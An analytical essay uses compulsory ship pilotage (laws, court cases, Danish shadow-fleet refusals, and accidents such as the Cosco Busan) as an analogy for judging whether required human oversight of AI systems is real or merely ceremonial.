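# When required human oversight is real and when it is ceremonial: compulsory ship pilotage and AI systems

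## Pilots, masters and the difference between a real and a ceremonial role

A maritime pilot is a mariner who knows one stretch of water in detail, boards ships as they enter or leave it, and directs their navigation there. Most pilots work in port approaches, rivers and narrow channels. In many of these waters, the law requires certain ships to take a licensed pilot. This is called compulsory pilotage. Few human roles required by law for safety have such a long written record, which includes more than two centuries of statutes, lawsuits, accident reports and disputes over fees. Much of the disagreement is about whether the pilot makes the ship safer or only satisfies a legal requirement.

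### Conduct and command

The master is the ship's captain, who commands the ship and is responsible for its safety whether or not a pilot is aboard. The pilot normally takes over the conduct of the ship, meaning the orders for course and speed. Britain's *Pilotage Act 1987* defines a pilot as "any person not belonging to a ship who has the conduct thereof". American federal law also licenses masters and mates to pilot their own ships, according to *Piloting Practices*, a chapter of a 1994 study of American pilotage published by National Academies Press, but they are not pilots in the sense used here.

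The master remains in command when a pilot is aboard. *Recommendations on training and certification and on operational procedures for maritime pilots* (2004), from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, states that the pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the officer of the watch of their duties for the ship's safety, and that they must ensure someone monitors the pilot's actions at all times. The Panama Canal is a partial exception, since the canal's operator accepts more of the liability in exchange for more control over each ship. Elsewhere, the pilot gives the orders, but the master is ultimately responsible for them and seldom overrules the pilot. The National Academies Press chapter found that masters rarely relieve pilots, though many question them about the passage.

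### An arrival, step by step

A pilot starts work before seeing the ship. The ship sends ahead its expected arrival time, length, draught and berth. Puget Sound Pilots' *Working with the Captain* describes how a pilot in one American district usually prepares by looking up the ship in a database, checking tides and currents, and planning the trip. A launch then carries the pilot out, the ship slows to 8 to 10 knots, and the pilot climbs a rope ladder up the side of the moving ship.

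The climb aboard is dangerous. AMSA's *Pilot transfer arrangements* (2026), a bulletin from Australia's maritime safety regulator, describes a case in which a ladder's side rope broke at the sixteenth step while a harbour pilot was climbing. The pilot held on by the arms and reached the deck unhurt. In a trial campaign on boarding equipment in February 2025, port inspectors in the Asia-Pacific region carried out 2,357 inspections and found faults on 169 ships, about one in fourteen. Stricter international rules take effect on 1 January 2028. Requiring a pilot therefore puts a person at risk as well as charging the ship a fee, and it would do so even if the requirement did nothing for the ship.

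The pilot and the master begin with a briefing on the bridge, called the master-pilot exchange. The master explains how the ship turns and stops and reports any problems with its machinery, equipment or crew. The pilot explains the route, the tide, the traffic and the use of tugs. They agree on a plan, what to do if it fails, and the language to use on the bridge. The ship's data card describes a new hull in open sea, so IMPA (2021), the international pilots' association, cautions pilots that the figures may be wrong in their waters. IMPA also advises pilots to refuse to proceed if a poor exchange leaves them thinking the passage is unsafe.

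ATSB's *Collision between container ship Maersk Shekou and tall ship STS Leeuwin II* (2025) gives a detailed timeline of one arrival. Two pilots boarded the 333-metre Maersk Shekou off Fremantle at 04:55 on 30 August 2024. The lead pilot began the exchange at once, explaining that the ship would use four tugs, keep the same speed for now, then wait near the entrance to enter in daylight. The second pilot set up the aerials of a portable navigation unit. At 05:00 the lead pilot radioed the port's traffic service and heard that the channel was clear. Between 05:31 and 05:43 the pilot told each tug master where to go.

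From then on the pilot steered the ship by voice. The pilot named a heading or an engine setting, and a helmsman or officer repeated it aloud before carrying it out. The repetition lets the pilot catch mistakes. At 06:13:40 the pilot ordered a heading of 083 degrees, and the helmsman, who had apparently missed the end, repeated only the first two digits. The pilot gave the order again, and by 06:13:45 the helmsman had it right. The crew were also supposed to watch the ship's progress against the plan and speak up. Less than a minute later the helmsman reported that the wheel was hard to port while the ship was swinging to starboard. The master passed this on, suggested more engine power, and with the pilot's agreement ordered full ahead.

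The Maersk Shekou was supposed to swing through 180 degrees inside the harbour and berth with its bow pointing out, ready to leave. Before reaching that point, it missed the turn into the inner harbour after lapses in monitoring across the whole bridge team, and struck the wharf and a tall ship. Normally, tugs push and pull the ship on the pilot's orders, the crew pass lines ashore, and the pilot's job is done. In most ports on the American East Coast, a specialist called a docking master takes over from the pilot to dock the ship.

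### What would be different without the role

Here, a required role is substantive to the extent that outcomes would be worse without it, and ceremonial if filling it satisfies the law and changes nothing else. For a pilot, the outcomes that count are collisions, groundings, spills and injuries, including the pilot's own. Some roles are more substantive than others, and a ceremonial role is not substantive at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight of AI systems in much the same way, by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

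"Without it" can mean without the pilot or without the law. According to the National Academies Press study, some American shipping companies said they hired independent pilots even where their own masters held the federal endorsement and could have taken the ship in themselves. Repealing a pilotage law would change little for such a company, even if its pilots prevent many accidents. The pilot's role can therefore be real even when the legal requirement makes little difference.

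The test is hard to apply because groundings are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that masters without pilots would ground their ships twice in 4,000 arrivals, and masters with pilots once. Pilots would then halve the accidents, but the outcome would be the same in 3,999 of the arrivals, so a single safe passage is almost no evidence of whether pilots make a difference.

People also call roles "ceremonial" when the fault is something else, such as price. A pilot may regularly keep ships off the rocks but belong to an association that holds the port's only franchise and charges far more than it could in open competition. The shipowner then has a fair complaint about the price, and the remedy is a lower tariff, but the pilot's role is real because ships would hit the rocks without it.

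Other roles exist so that someone can take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A pure example would be a drone supervisor who cannot alter the flight but whose name goes on the crash report. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. A blame-taking role is not strictly ceremonial, because it changes who pays or who loses a job, but it does not change how likely a crash is.

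Some roles continue after the reason for them has gone. Suppose a law requires a pilot because of sandbars, and a harbour authority later dredges the sandbars away. The reason for the master's role in docking has weakened rather than disappeared. Traditionally, the master was the best person to dock a ship because nobody knew it better, so most American state laws left docking out of compulsory pilotage. By the 1990s, according to the National Academies Press chapter, modern operating practice had reduced that familiarity. Such changes can take a long time to notice, partly because the people in the role may be skilled and conscientious.

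### What a person needs in order to make a difference

Nobody can observe directly what would have happened without a pilot, so it is easier to ask whether the pilot was in a position to change anything. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four requirements. These requirements fit a pilot surprisingly well.

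Causal power is the ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects. A pilot has this power through the helm, the engine and the tugs, and through the right to refuse a dangerous ship. Sterz and colleagues contrast real options with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where others ignore the overseer's input by default. A pilot whose orders the helmsman cannot understand has only pseudo-options. Anchoring a ship that is late for its berth is unattractive but still a real option.

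Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what would reduce it. It does not require perfect knowledge. The pilot already knows the channel's depths, tidal streams and bends, and learns about the ship from the exchange with the master. A pilot who skips the exchange has to guess about the ship.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. Drink, lack of sleep and boredom can all undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing driverless vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Under the IMO recommendations, pilots should be rested, alert and able to give "undivided attention" for the whole passage. That is harder on a straight channel in fine weather than on a winding river.

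The last requirement is fitting intentions, which means the person has to want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests due weight. Conflicting duties probably undermine these intentions more often than ill will does. In the National Academies Press study, pilots said that a formal duty to report unsafe ships could leave them caught between the authorities and the master whose cooperation they needed on the bridge.

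Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their four conditions. In their view, it makes those conditions more likely to be met, since a competent person is better at staying informed and at using what power they have. They also regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and use "effective" to mean effective enough for the setting.

An overseer can meet all four requirements and still not have a substantive role, because the requirements describe only the overseer, while the test compares what happens with and without one. If the master knows the channel as well as the pilot does, a pilot with full power, knowledge, self-control and goodwill may add nothing. It is much safer to conclude that a pilot who lacks one of the four altogether is unlikely to be preventing accidents.

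### The pilot who says nothing

In another case, a pilot boards the ship, stands at the window for two hours without speaking and signs the bill. The master, who has brought this ship in many times, gives all the orders. The ship berths safely and has complied with the law.

These facts could describe a pilot who has followed every heading, has noticed that the tide is running harder than forecast, and would have spoken as soon as the ship slid towards the shallow side. They could also describe a pilot who has not been paying attention.

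Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a human who is a "gate", whose contribution a process needs to reach a decision, and one who is a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A pilot who gives the helm orders is a gate. The silent pilot is at most a switch. Baum and Laux argue that when a switch watches and rightly leaves things alone, the result is the same as if nobody had been there, but the watching still matters because the switch would have intervened if the result had been bad. The two pilots differ only in what each would have done if the passage had gone worse. A mandatory sign-off makes its holder a gate, however little thought goes into it, but Baum and Laux deny that approving everything without judgment makes someone an overseer.

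An observer who sees the licence, the signed bill and the undamaged ship cannot tell the pilots apart. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, find the same weakness in checklists for AI oversight. An auditor can confirm that the overseer had training and that a stop button exists without knowing whether the overseer catches errors. Signatures on the bridge are also weak evidence. IMPA reminds pilots that initialling a ship's data card could be taken as confirming that the data are accurate, and that a form should supplement the conversation, never replace it.

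The conversation between pilot and master is more informative. A vigilant pilot will have asked about the engine and agreed a plan with the master, and an observer can use that plan to interpret the pilot's later silences. ATSB's *Ineffective bridge resource management, distraction contributed to boxship’s collision with Leeuwin* (2025) describes how investigators at Fremantle reviewed the audio from the ship's data recorder and found that the lead pilot never gave a helm order of 10 degrees to port. They could identify the omission because the plan called for that order at that point. An observer of the silent pilot could likewise compare the ship's track with the plan and look for departures on which the pilot did not comment.

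If the ship kept to the plan throughout, even a perfect recording can't show whether a pilot's role was real or ceremonial. The observer then has to create a problem, by putting both pilots in a simulator with a drifting ship or a misheard order and noting who speaks up, and how soon. Langer and colleagues describe the equivalent for AI, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers check whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Such studies are expensive, and their results may not apply in other settings. A cheaper but weaker check would be to ask the pilot, once on the quay, where the ship came closest to danger.

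Many people who work with AI systems are moving into the silent pilot's position. Experts increasingly check a system's work on tasks they once did themselves, as Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, and the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Agentic systems, which pursue goals through many steps on their own, make this harder. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) records a concern that they may be fundamentally incompatible with a duty of human oversight. The more often a system is right, the harder it is to tell a careful overseer from an idle one. Pilotage provides evidence on seven conditions that might keep such a role real: compulsion, or what exactly the law requires; the authority to give orders and have them obeyed; liability for mistakes; a measured effect on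 accidents; competence, and some way to test it; independence from those who profit from the role; and physical presence on the bridge.

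## Whether the law compels payment, presence or control

Statutes that are all called compulsory pilotage require quite different things. A ship may have to pay for a pilot, carry one, or let one direct it. It can meet a duty to pay without taking a pilot aboard, and it can meet a duty to carry a pilot even if the pilot stands silently at the window.

### Paying for a pilot

Pennsylvania's pilotage act of 1803 required ships in foreign trade, and any ship of 75 tons or more sailing to or from a port outside the river, to "receive a pilot" on the Delaware. A master who refused owed half the usual fee, which went to a charity for "distressed and decayed pilots" and their widows and children. An inbound ship owed nothing if no pilot had offered his services before it reached Reedy Island.

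A Philadelphia merchant named Cooley, the consignee of two ships that had sailed without pilots, refused to pay the half-fee and argued that it was an unconstitutional tax. In *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1852), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. The court reasoned that the charge protected lives and property by discouraging masters from turning pilots away. It also thought it fair to reward pilots who had gone out, at some expense and danger, to meet a ship that then declined their help. The court accepted that the charge would fall both on the master who "rashly refuses" a pilot and on one who "does not need" a pilot. On the fairness argument, the half-fee is a retainer that keeps pilots waiting off the river mouth for the ships that need them, so a ship's payment is not evidence that it needed a pilot.

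New York went further in 1857, requiring a master who refused a pilot to "pay pilotage as if one had been employed". The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether this amounted to compulsion in *The China*, decided in its December 1868 term. A British steamer had sunk a brig off Sandy Hook through its pilot's fault, and the steamer's owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of someone the law had forced on them. Their own lawyer acknowledged an earlier ruling that a half-fee did not compel a ship to take a pilot. The court held that New York's law did. It reasoned that a master could still refuse a pilot and take the consequences if the penalty were a fine, prison, or the loss of the ship or its cargo, so penalties differ only in how strongly they compel.

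That seems right, because the less a master saves by refusing a pilot, the less reason he has to refuse. If the fee were, say, $100, refusing would save $100 where pilotage is voluntary, $50 under Pennsylvania's law and nothing under New York's. A New York master who owed the full fee either way had little reason to refuse, unless the pilot was likely to be a nuisance or delay the ship. So a law that let masters refuse a pilot if they paid the fee probably put pilots aboard nearly as often as a flat requirement would have.

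Other payment rules are harder to explain as safety measures. An old act held by the Maryland State Archives required certain unlicensed vessels on the Chesapeake to take the first pilot who offered or pay that pilot in full. An inbound vessel did not have to pay, however, if it got a licence from the board of pilots after arriving and before going back to sea. The rule may have encouraged owners to get licences for later voyages, but it could not have made a passage already completed safer.

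### Carrying a pilot and obeying one

Australia requires the pilot to be present. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Marine Order 54 (Coastal pilotage) 2014* lists five compulsory pilotage areas around the Great Barrier Reef and the Torres Strait. As made in 2014, it requires the pilot to give the master "information and advice" to assist safe navigation. That duty does not oblige the master to follow the advice. A pilot who can only advise can still prevent an accident if the master listens.

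Britain's Pilotage Act 1987 is worded more strongly. In a compulsory area, a ship must be under the pilotage of an authorised pilot or of an officer with an exemption certificate. Since the Act defines a pilot as someone who has the conduct of the ship, a master who took a pilot aboard and then ignored every order would arguably be in breach. The main offence is narrower than the duty. A master commits it by carrying on without a pilot after an authorised pilot has offered to take charge, so a harbour that sends nobody can't prosecute under that provision. Pennsylvania's Reedy Island rule worked similarly.

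Under the U.S. Code's *Federal pilots required*, a coastwise seagoing ship, meaning one trading between American ports, must be "under the direction and control of a pilot" with a federal licence. This wording appears to compel control, but when the pilot is the ship's own master or mate, who already had control, the statute in practice requires that person to know the route.

The Panama Canal's navigation rules compel full pilot control. The canal assigns a pilot who controls the ship's movement, and the master cannot use one of the ship's officers instead.

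### Which ships have to comply

Most pilotage laws use a few measurable facts about the ship to estimate risk. British harbour authorities decide whether compulsory pilotage is needed for safety, and may limit it to particular kinds of ship, areas or conditions. They cannot impose it on ships under 20 metres long or on fishing boats under 47.5 metres. In Denmark, the requirement depends on what the ship has on board. The Danish Maritime Authority's *When am I required to take a pilot?* lists oil, chemicals, gases, highly radioactive material, more than 5,000 tonnes of the ship's own fuel, and empty oil tanks that the crew have neither cleaned nor made safe.

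Length and cargo roughly indicate how much harm a grounding would cause, but other triggers depend on something else, such as the trade a ship is in. In 1832 Pennsylvania excused ships in its own coal trade from the half-fee. These may have been small, regular traders whose masters knew the river, or the state may have wanted to help its coal industry. Cooley's side argued that the exemption proved the law was never really about pilotage. The Supreme Court replied that legislatures everywhere made such distinctions by size and trade, and it left the exemption to Pennsylvania's discretion.

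In the United States the trigger also depends on who has the power to legislate. In 1789 the first Congress provided that pilots would "continue to be regulated" under existing state laws, or under laws the states might later pass, until Congress made its own rules. Cooley's case tested whether the states could regulate pilotage at all, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce. The majority held that some parts of commerce need one national rule, while pilotage needs rules that fit each port. Justice McLean, dissenting, thought the half-fee was fair but argued that state pilot laws had force only because Congress had adopted them, so Pennsylvania could not write a new one in 1803.

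The U.S. Code's *State regulation of pilots* still leaves the regulation of pilots to the states unless federal law provides otherwise. However, a state may not require one of its own pilots on most coastwise ships (U.S. Code, 2021), which come under the federal rule instead. If a state requires no pilot on a ship in foreign trade, the U.S. Code's *Federal pilots authorized* lets the federal government require one.

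In the United States, a ship's destination can determine whether it needs a state pilot. An American ship bound for Rotterdam will usually need one to leave port. If the same ship takes the same channel at the same draught on its way to Boston, its own mate can pilot it with a federal endorsement. National Academies Press' *Pilotage Administration*, a chapter of the 1994 study of American pilotage, concluded that jurisdiction rested on "factors other than navigation and safety needs". It also found that a commercial vessel whose papers limited it to inland routes could travel from New York to Boston, or from Philadelphia to Norfolk, with no pilotage requirement, so long as it stayed inside a legal boundary line.

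The American rules, taken as a whole, are therefore poor evidence of which ships need an independent pilot, though state pilots may still be useful on the ships that must take them.

### Officers who pilot their own ships

A pilotage exemption certificate lets a ship's own officer navigate a compulsory area without a pilot. Under the British Act, the harbour authority must grant one to an applicant whose skill, experience and local knowledge are sufficient to pilot the ship. It may set an examination, but it may not require more than it does of people applying to become pilots. Only masters and first mates could apply until 2013, when Parliament opened the certificates to other deck officers.

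The American federal endorsement serves a similar purpose. In 1994 an applicant for an original pilot's licence needed at least 36 months' service and 12 to 20 round trips over the route, and had to pass a written knowledge test. National Academies Press noted that nobody tested practical piloting skill. Once qualified, the officer could pilot any coastwise ship within the licence's limits, even without experience of that kind of ship or recent practice on the route.

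Exemptions can cover a lot of traffic. In Danish ports, officers with exemption certificates accounted for 24% of piloted movements in 2014 and 35% in 2017, according to *Evaluering af modernisering af lodsområdet* (2018), an evaluation submitted to the Danish parliament. The certificates were concentrated in ports with refuelling, offshore and construction work, where the same vessels call frequently.

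Defenders of compulsory pilotage say the exemptions behind such figures prove that the duty is about competence. They argue that the law is meant to put someone on the bridge who knows the water, and a ferry mate who makes the crossing twice a day plainly does. Critics say that if a third of the traffic can manage without a pilot, the requirement was too broad, and other ships were probably paying for help they did not need either.

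These readings conflict less than they seem to. Exempting an officer who has passed an examination implies that an independent pilot would add little to that officer's local knowledge, but not that a pilot would add little on a bulk carrier's first visit. The critics have a better case where an exemption depends on the trade or the cargo and nobody examines the officer, as with Pennsylvania's coal ships. Comparing the accident rates of exempt and piloted ships would be of limited help, since exempt ships tend to be regular callers with practised crews and would probably have fewer accidents anyway.

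Both readings also assume that the certificate holder will be on the bridge. The grounding of the Exxon Valdez casts doubt on this. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the tanker left the oil terminal at Valdez, Alaska, on the night of 23 March 1989 with an independent pilot, who disembarked once the ship was through the narrows. The master held the federal endorsement for the rest of the route through Prince William Sound. The ship moved out of its traffic lane to avoid ice, and shortly before it was due to turn back, the master went below and left the third mate, who had no endorsement for those waters, in charge. The ship turned too late, struck Bligh Reef and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil.

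The board blamed the mate's fatigue and workload, the master's impairment by alcohol, the company's crewing, and weaknesses in the Coast Guard's traffic service and in pilotage. Nobody suggested that the master did not know where the reef was. The master had the required knowledge, but also had a whole ship to run and could leave the bridge without interrupting the voyage. An independent pilot is aboard for a few hours to do only one task. A written examination would not detect this difference, though one accident cannot show how often it matters.

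### Where compulsion runs out

A country can refuse to let a ship into port without a pilot. It has much less power over a ship that is only passing through, because the law of the sea protects passage through international straits.

Australia has nevertheless tried to compel pilotage in one such strait, the shallow, reef-filled Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea. In 2005 an IMO committee recommended that governments tell their ships to comply with Australia's pilotage system there, and in 2006 Australia made it compulsory. The United States and Singapore objected that the IMO had only made a recommendation, which a coastal state could not turn into a condition of passage. Australia kept the rule but said it would not stop or board a ship in transit. It would instead prosecute the master or owner if the ship later called at an Australian port. The rule therefore has force for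 a bulk carrier that trades regularly with Queensland, but almost none for a ship that never intends to visit Australia.

Denmark requires even less. Ships carrying listed dangerous cargoes must take a pilot if they use Danish ports, but ships in innocent passage, which pass through without calling at a port, need not take one whatever they carry. An 1857 treaty also guarantees free navigation through the Danish straits, the main way out of the Baltic. The IMO recommends that ships drawing 11 metres or more take a pilot along the whole deep-water route from Gedser to Skagen, including the Great Belt between the main Danish islands. If a ship ignores the recommendation, the Danish Maritime Authority reports it to the country whose flag it flies.

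The water is hard to navigate. Tankers loaded with Russian crude draw 14 to 15 metres and must make two 40-degree turns in quick succession near the island of Agersø, in a channel less than a mile wide, according to Bloomberg's *Oil Spill Fears Mount as Russia Tankers Reject Key Danish Pilots* (2024).

For years the recommendation worked about as well as a law could have. In 2012, 99.9% of the relevant oil tankers passing the Great Belt followed it, as did 96.3% of all ships with a draught of 11 metres or more, according to Danish figures reported in SAFETY4SEA's *IMO recommendation when passing Great Belt*. Danish officials partly credited a group of shipping associations that urged their members to comply. Owners also had to consider their flag state's opinion, and presumably those of their insurers and customers.

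The Danish evaluation shows that pilot use had slipped somewhat well before the war in Ukraine. Between 2015 and 2017, the share of deep-draught ships taking a pilot along the whole route fell from 82.6% to 79.9%. The share held at about 92% among tankers but fell from 68.7% to 66% among dry-cargo ships. On the stretch through the Great Belt, however, about 97% of all these ships still had a pilot. Many owners were taking one for the hard part and saving money on the rest. A new boarding point made that easier, and some companies told the evaluators they saw no value in a pilot for the northern leg. Maritime Danmark's *Indberetninger til lodstilsynet eksploderer* (2014) had already found that many reported breaches involved ships that had put their pilot ashore at Grenaa, short of Skagen. Owners seem to have been judging where a pilot was worth the money rather than rejecting pilots altogether.

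The refusals of 2024 were different because they involved a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with undeclared owners and doubtful insurance, which carried Russian oil in response to Western sanctions. From May to July 2024, 20% of the shadow-fleet tankers carrying Russian oil through the straits declined a pilot, up from 4% a year earlier, according to data compiled by Bloomberg and Danwatch, a Danish investigative outlet. The Maritime Executive's *One in Five Russian Tankers Refuse Pilots in Danish Straits* (2024) put refusals at 10 to 14% of passing tankers early that year and as high as 27% between May and July. Refusing a pilot saved about $10,000 a trip.

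The 99.9% compliance figure for 2012 covers all deep-draught oil tankers in the Great Belt, while the 80% figure for 2024 covers only the shadow fleet, so the difference between them doesn't measure the fall in compliance among all tankers. But by 2024 the shadow fleet was carrying six in ten shipments of Russian crude. Even if every other tanker took a pilot, about 12% of those shipments were going through without one, which is still a large change from one tanker in a thousand in 2012.

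The most likely explanation is that the old pressures only worked on owners with something to lose. An owner who changes a ship's flag has little to fear from a letter to the flag state, and an owner nobody can identify has no reputation to protect. The ships that most needed a pilot, with worn-out equipment and crews who did not know the straits, became the most likely to refuse one. A voluntary rule can have high overall compliance for years and still fail to reach the ships that pose the most risk.

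It is less clear whether the refusals have caused accidents. Danwatch found almost 100 internal Danish navy reports and said many ships without pilots had sailed dangerously or could not be reached by radio. The Maritime Executive also points to a March 2024 collision involving the tanker Andromeda Star, but does not say whether the tanker had a pilot.

The traffic has continued. The Danish Maritime Authority counted 292 voyages by EU-sanctioned ships through Danish waters in 2025, according to Ritzau's *Authorities registered 292 shadow fleet voyages last year* (2026). Andersen (2026), in *Unik optælling*, reports that the newspaper B.T. tracked 34 sanctioned tankers in the straits in one week of October 2026, up from 24 in a similar count a year earlier. The two counts must measure different things, since 24 a week would be more than 1,200 a year. Neither records how many of the ships took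 a pilot, so refusal rates may have risen or fallen considerably since 2024.

Denmark has meanwhile looked for duties it can impose on ships in transit. With Sweden and the European Commission, it led a change to the reporting systems for the Great Belt and the Sound, which the IMO adopted in May 2026. Ships passing through will have to report their insurance certificates, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *IMO adopts amendments to BELTREP and SOUNDREP in the Danish straits* (2026). That should help Denmark find out who would pay for a spill, but it doesn't require ships to take a pilot.

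## Who is in charge when a pilot is aboard

The master keeps command while the pilot has conduct of the ship's navigation, and must overrule the pilot's orders if they endanger the ship. The master therefore oversees the pilot, but this oversight is ceremonial if the master would never overrule a pilot, however much power the law grants.

### The master's duty to intervene

Canada's Pilotage Act makes the pilot who is conducting a ship "responsible to the master" for navigating it safely, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *The operational relationship between ship masters/watchkeeping officers and marine pilots* (1995). The pilot therefore answers to a master who usually knows the local waters less well.

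The US National Transportation Safety Board (2009), in its report *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan*, describes the master's duty. (An allision is a moving ship's collision with a fixed object.) The master must be ready to act if the pilot endangers the ship or anything along its route, and to take over at short notice if the pilot falls ill or loses the master's confidence. That requires knowing where the ship should be at any given moment.

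The master must also judge when danger begins. Taking over at the first doubt replaces someone who knows the channel with someone who may not, perhaps halfway through a turn, but waiting for proof of danger may leave too little time to act. Asking a question is far less disruptive than taking over, so a master who asks early which light lies ahead probably does more good than one who intervenes only in an emergency.

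Taking over can also cause accidents, and a second qualified person is a danger if the helmsman does not know whose orders to follow. In August 1990 the master of the tanker Lake Anina kept control while turning the ship in the port of Montreal because he believed he knew its handling better than the pilot did. He was counting on the pilot's advice, but they disagreed about how to use the helm and engine, and the ship grounded over a buried pipeline. One pilot, who had started carrying a tape recorder, told the Canadian investigators that masters had several times given the helmsman orders that differed from the pilot's own, nearly causing collisions and groundings.

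### Why two people should be safer than one

Having both a pilot and an attentive crew is meant to ensure that an accident requires two failures instead of one. This works only if each person has enough information to recognise the other's error, is watching when it happens, and speaks up, and if the other then listens.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these premises. Suppose a pilot misses 1 navigational error in 100, and a crew working independently misses 1 in 10. Both miss the same error with probability 1/100 × 1/10, so 1 error in 1,000 gets through. The crew is ten times as likely as the pilot to miss an error, but it still catches nine-tenths of the errors the pilot misses.

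Suppose the crew watches only half the time. It misses 1 error in 10 while watching and every error while not watching, for an average of (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 1), or 0.55. Since the pilot's error rate is 1 in 100, 5.5 errors in 1,000 get through. A crew that always watches but mentions only half of the errors it notices lets through just as many, because it catches only 45 errors in 100.

The multiplication also assumes that the pilot and the crew fail independently. Suppose half the errors the pilot misses come from a faulty instrument that also misleads the crew. Those 5 in 1,000 all get through, along with a tenth of the other 5, for a total of 5.5 in 1,000, even if the crew never looks away and always speaks up. Thick fog can have a similar effect because it makes errors harder for everyone to see.

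In each case the crew still helps, since the pilot alone would let through 10 in 1,000. But most of the benefit is gone, even though the ship's paperwork may be unchanged.

### What masters, officers and pilots said of one another

The Canadian board's study is the most direct test of whether crews watch and speak up. Its investigators started with 273 accidents and lesser incidents that happened in Canadian pilotage waters between February 1981 and May 1992 while a pilot was conducting the ship. They attributed 200 mainly to human factors. In 84 of those, the main problem was a misunderstanding between the pilot and the master, inattention by the pilot or the watch officer, or a lack of communication between the pilot and the watch officer. In another 91, it was a misjudgement by the pilot or the master.

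The board then sent a questionnaire to 1,300 pilots, masters and ships' officers. Each of its 20 multiple-choice questions began "In my experience", to discourage people from reciting the rules. A quarter of the recipients replied: 130 pilots, 142 masters and 52 bridge officers. Investigators also held 34 interviews to help interpret the answers.

More than 80% of each group said that communication on the bridge was always or often effective. They agreed much less about particulars.

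| What happens on the bridge | Masters | Bridge officers | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer of the watch monitors the ship's movements (always or often) | 95% | 96% | about 50% |
| The officer asks when unsure of the pilot's intentions (always or often) | 76% | over 90% | 39% |
| The ship's side tells the pilot how the ship manoeuvres (always) | 75% | 71% | 19% |
| The pilot tells the master the manoeuvring plan (always or often) | 49% | 58% | 79% |
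| The pilot makes sure the officer has understood orders (always) | 50% | 50% | 84% |

Each group thought better of its own conduct than the others did. The board suggested that officers might be plotting the ship's position without telling the pilot, who would then feel alone. That would explain part of the disagreement about monitoring. An officer who plots silently is still a safeguard, as long as they speak up when the ship leaves its track.

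Among masters, 92% said that bridge officers were at least sometimes reluctant to question a pilot's decision, and about four in five officers agreed. More than one officer in ten said they were always reluctant. The officers' answers are more credible than most of the others because the officers were admitting a fault of their own. Officers also said that they ask when unsure, which is compatible with this reluctance because asking a pilot to repeat an order is much easier than suggesting that the order is wrong.

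Interviews helped explain why masters and pilots exchanged so little information. Each assumed that the other already knew what mattered or would ask. Some pilots complained that masters used the pilot's arrival as a chance to sleep. Canada's transport department had rejected a proposal that pilotage authorities publish passage plans, arguing that a pilot must constantly adjust to wind, current and traffic, so a plan made in advance would have little value. The board replied that a pilot could still tell the crew what he intended to do. It was right, because a crew needs some plan, even one that changes, to notice a departure from it.

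The survey is limited because three-quarters of the people approached did not answer, and the rest described their own and their colleagues' behaviour from memory. The accident figures can't show how dangerous poor teamwork is, because nobody counted the passages on which a crew was equally silent and the ship arrived safely. Individual cases show how poor teamwork can do harm. In April 1993 the pilot of the Canadian Explorer fell asleep on the St. Lawrence River. The officer of the watch was not effectively monitoring the ship's progress, and the ship touched bottom.

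The board's main remedy was training in bridge resource management, in which people on the bridge monitor, cross-check and challenge one another. This includes holding briefings, agreeing on who does what, and making junior officers feel free to question senior ones. One early programme brought together a Swedish marine insurer, six maritime organisations and the airline SAS. Canadian representatives of pilots and ships' officers were less sure that courses in human factors would be useful.

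### Cosco Busan

The container ship Cosco Busan was due to leave Oakland, California, on the morning of 7 November 2007. The pilot, John Cota, boarded at about 06:20 in dense fog. He had 26 years' experience on San Francisco Bay. The master was on his first visit to the bay and had joined the ship's management company two weeks earlier. The master asked whether the ship could go, and Cota replied that they would see how the visibility developed.

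The pilot, Cota, and the ship's side exchanged printed cards, and Cota wrote "rec'd only" when he signed for the ship's card. At 06:30 the third officer filled in a checklist recording that master and pilot had discussed and agreed the passage plan, the weather and the use of the tug. The ship's voice recorder picked up no such discussion. Cota later told investigators he had handed over his own card and expected the master to read it and ask any questions. The master said he had not wanted to make the pilot "feel uncomfortable or unwelcome", and that the pilot's "cold face" had discouraged conversation.

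The Cosco Busan sailed at about 08:00, when visibility was between an eighth and a quarter of a nautical mile. The harbour's safety plan advised ships not to leave their berths in less than half a mile, and the pilots of six other large ships decided to wait, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prison Sentence for Cosco Busan pilot*. A crew member remarked in Mandarin that American ships would not be under way in such conditions, but nobody said this to Cota, the pilot.

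The ship had to pass through a 2,200-foot gap between two towers of the Bay Bridge. At about 08:22 Cota asked the master about red triangles on the electronic chart, which were standard symbols for the buoys on either side of one of the towers. The master answered, "This is on bridge." Cota apparently took this to mean that the triangles marked the centre of the gap. He thought the radar picture had become unreliable, so he began steering for the triangles. Investigators later found that the radar was working properly.

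Just before 08:28 an operator at the port's traffic service, who could see the ship well south of its expected track, radioed to ask what Cota intended. The operator gave the ship's heading as 235 degrees, but that was its course over the ground, which differed from the heading because the ship was turning in a current. Cota answered that he was steering 280, when the true heading was 262. He asked the master again whether the point on the chart was the centre of the bridge, and the master said, "Yeah." At 08:29 the lookout at the bow reported the bridge column. The ship hit the tower's protective fender about a minute later. The impact tore a 212-foot gash in the ship's side and spilled about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil. The oil killed more than 2,500 birds and cost over $70 million to clean up.

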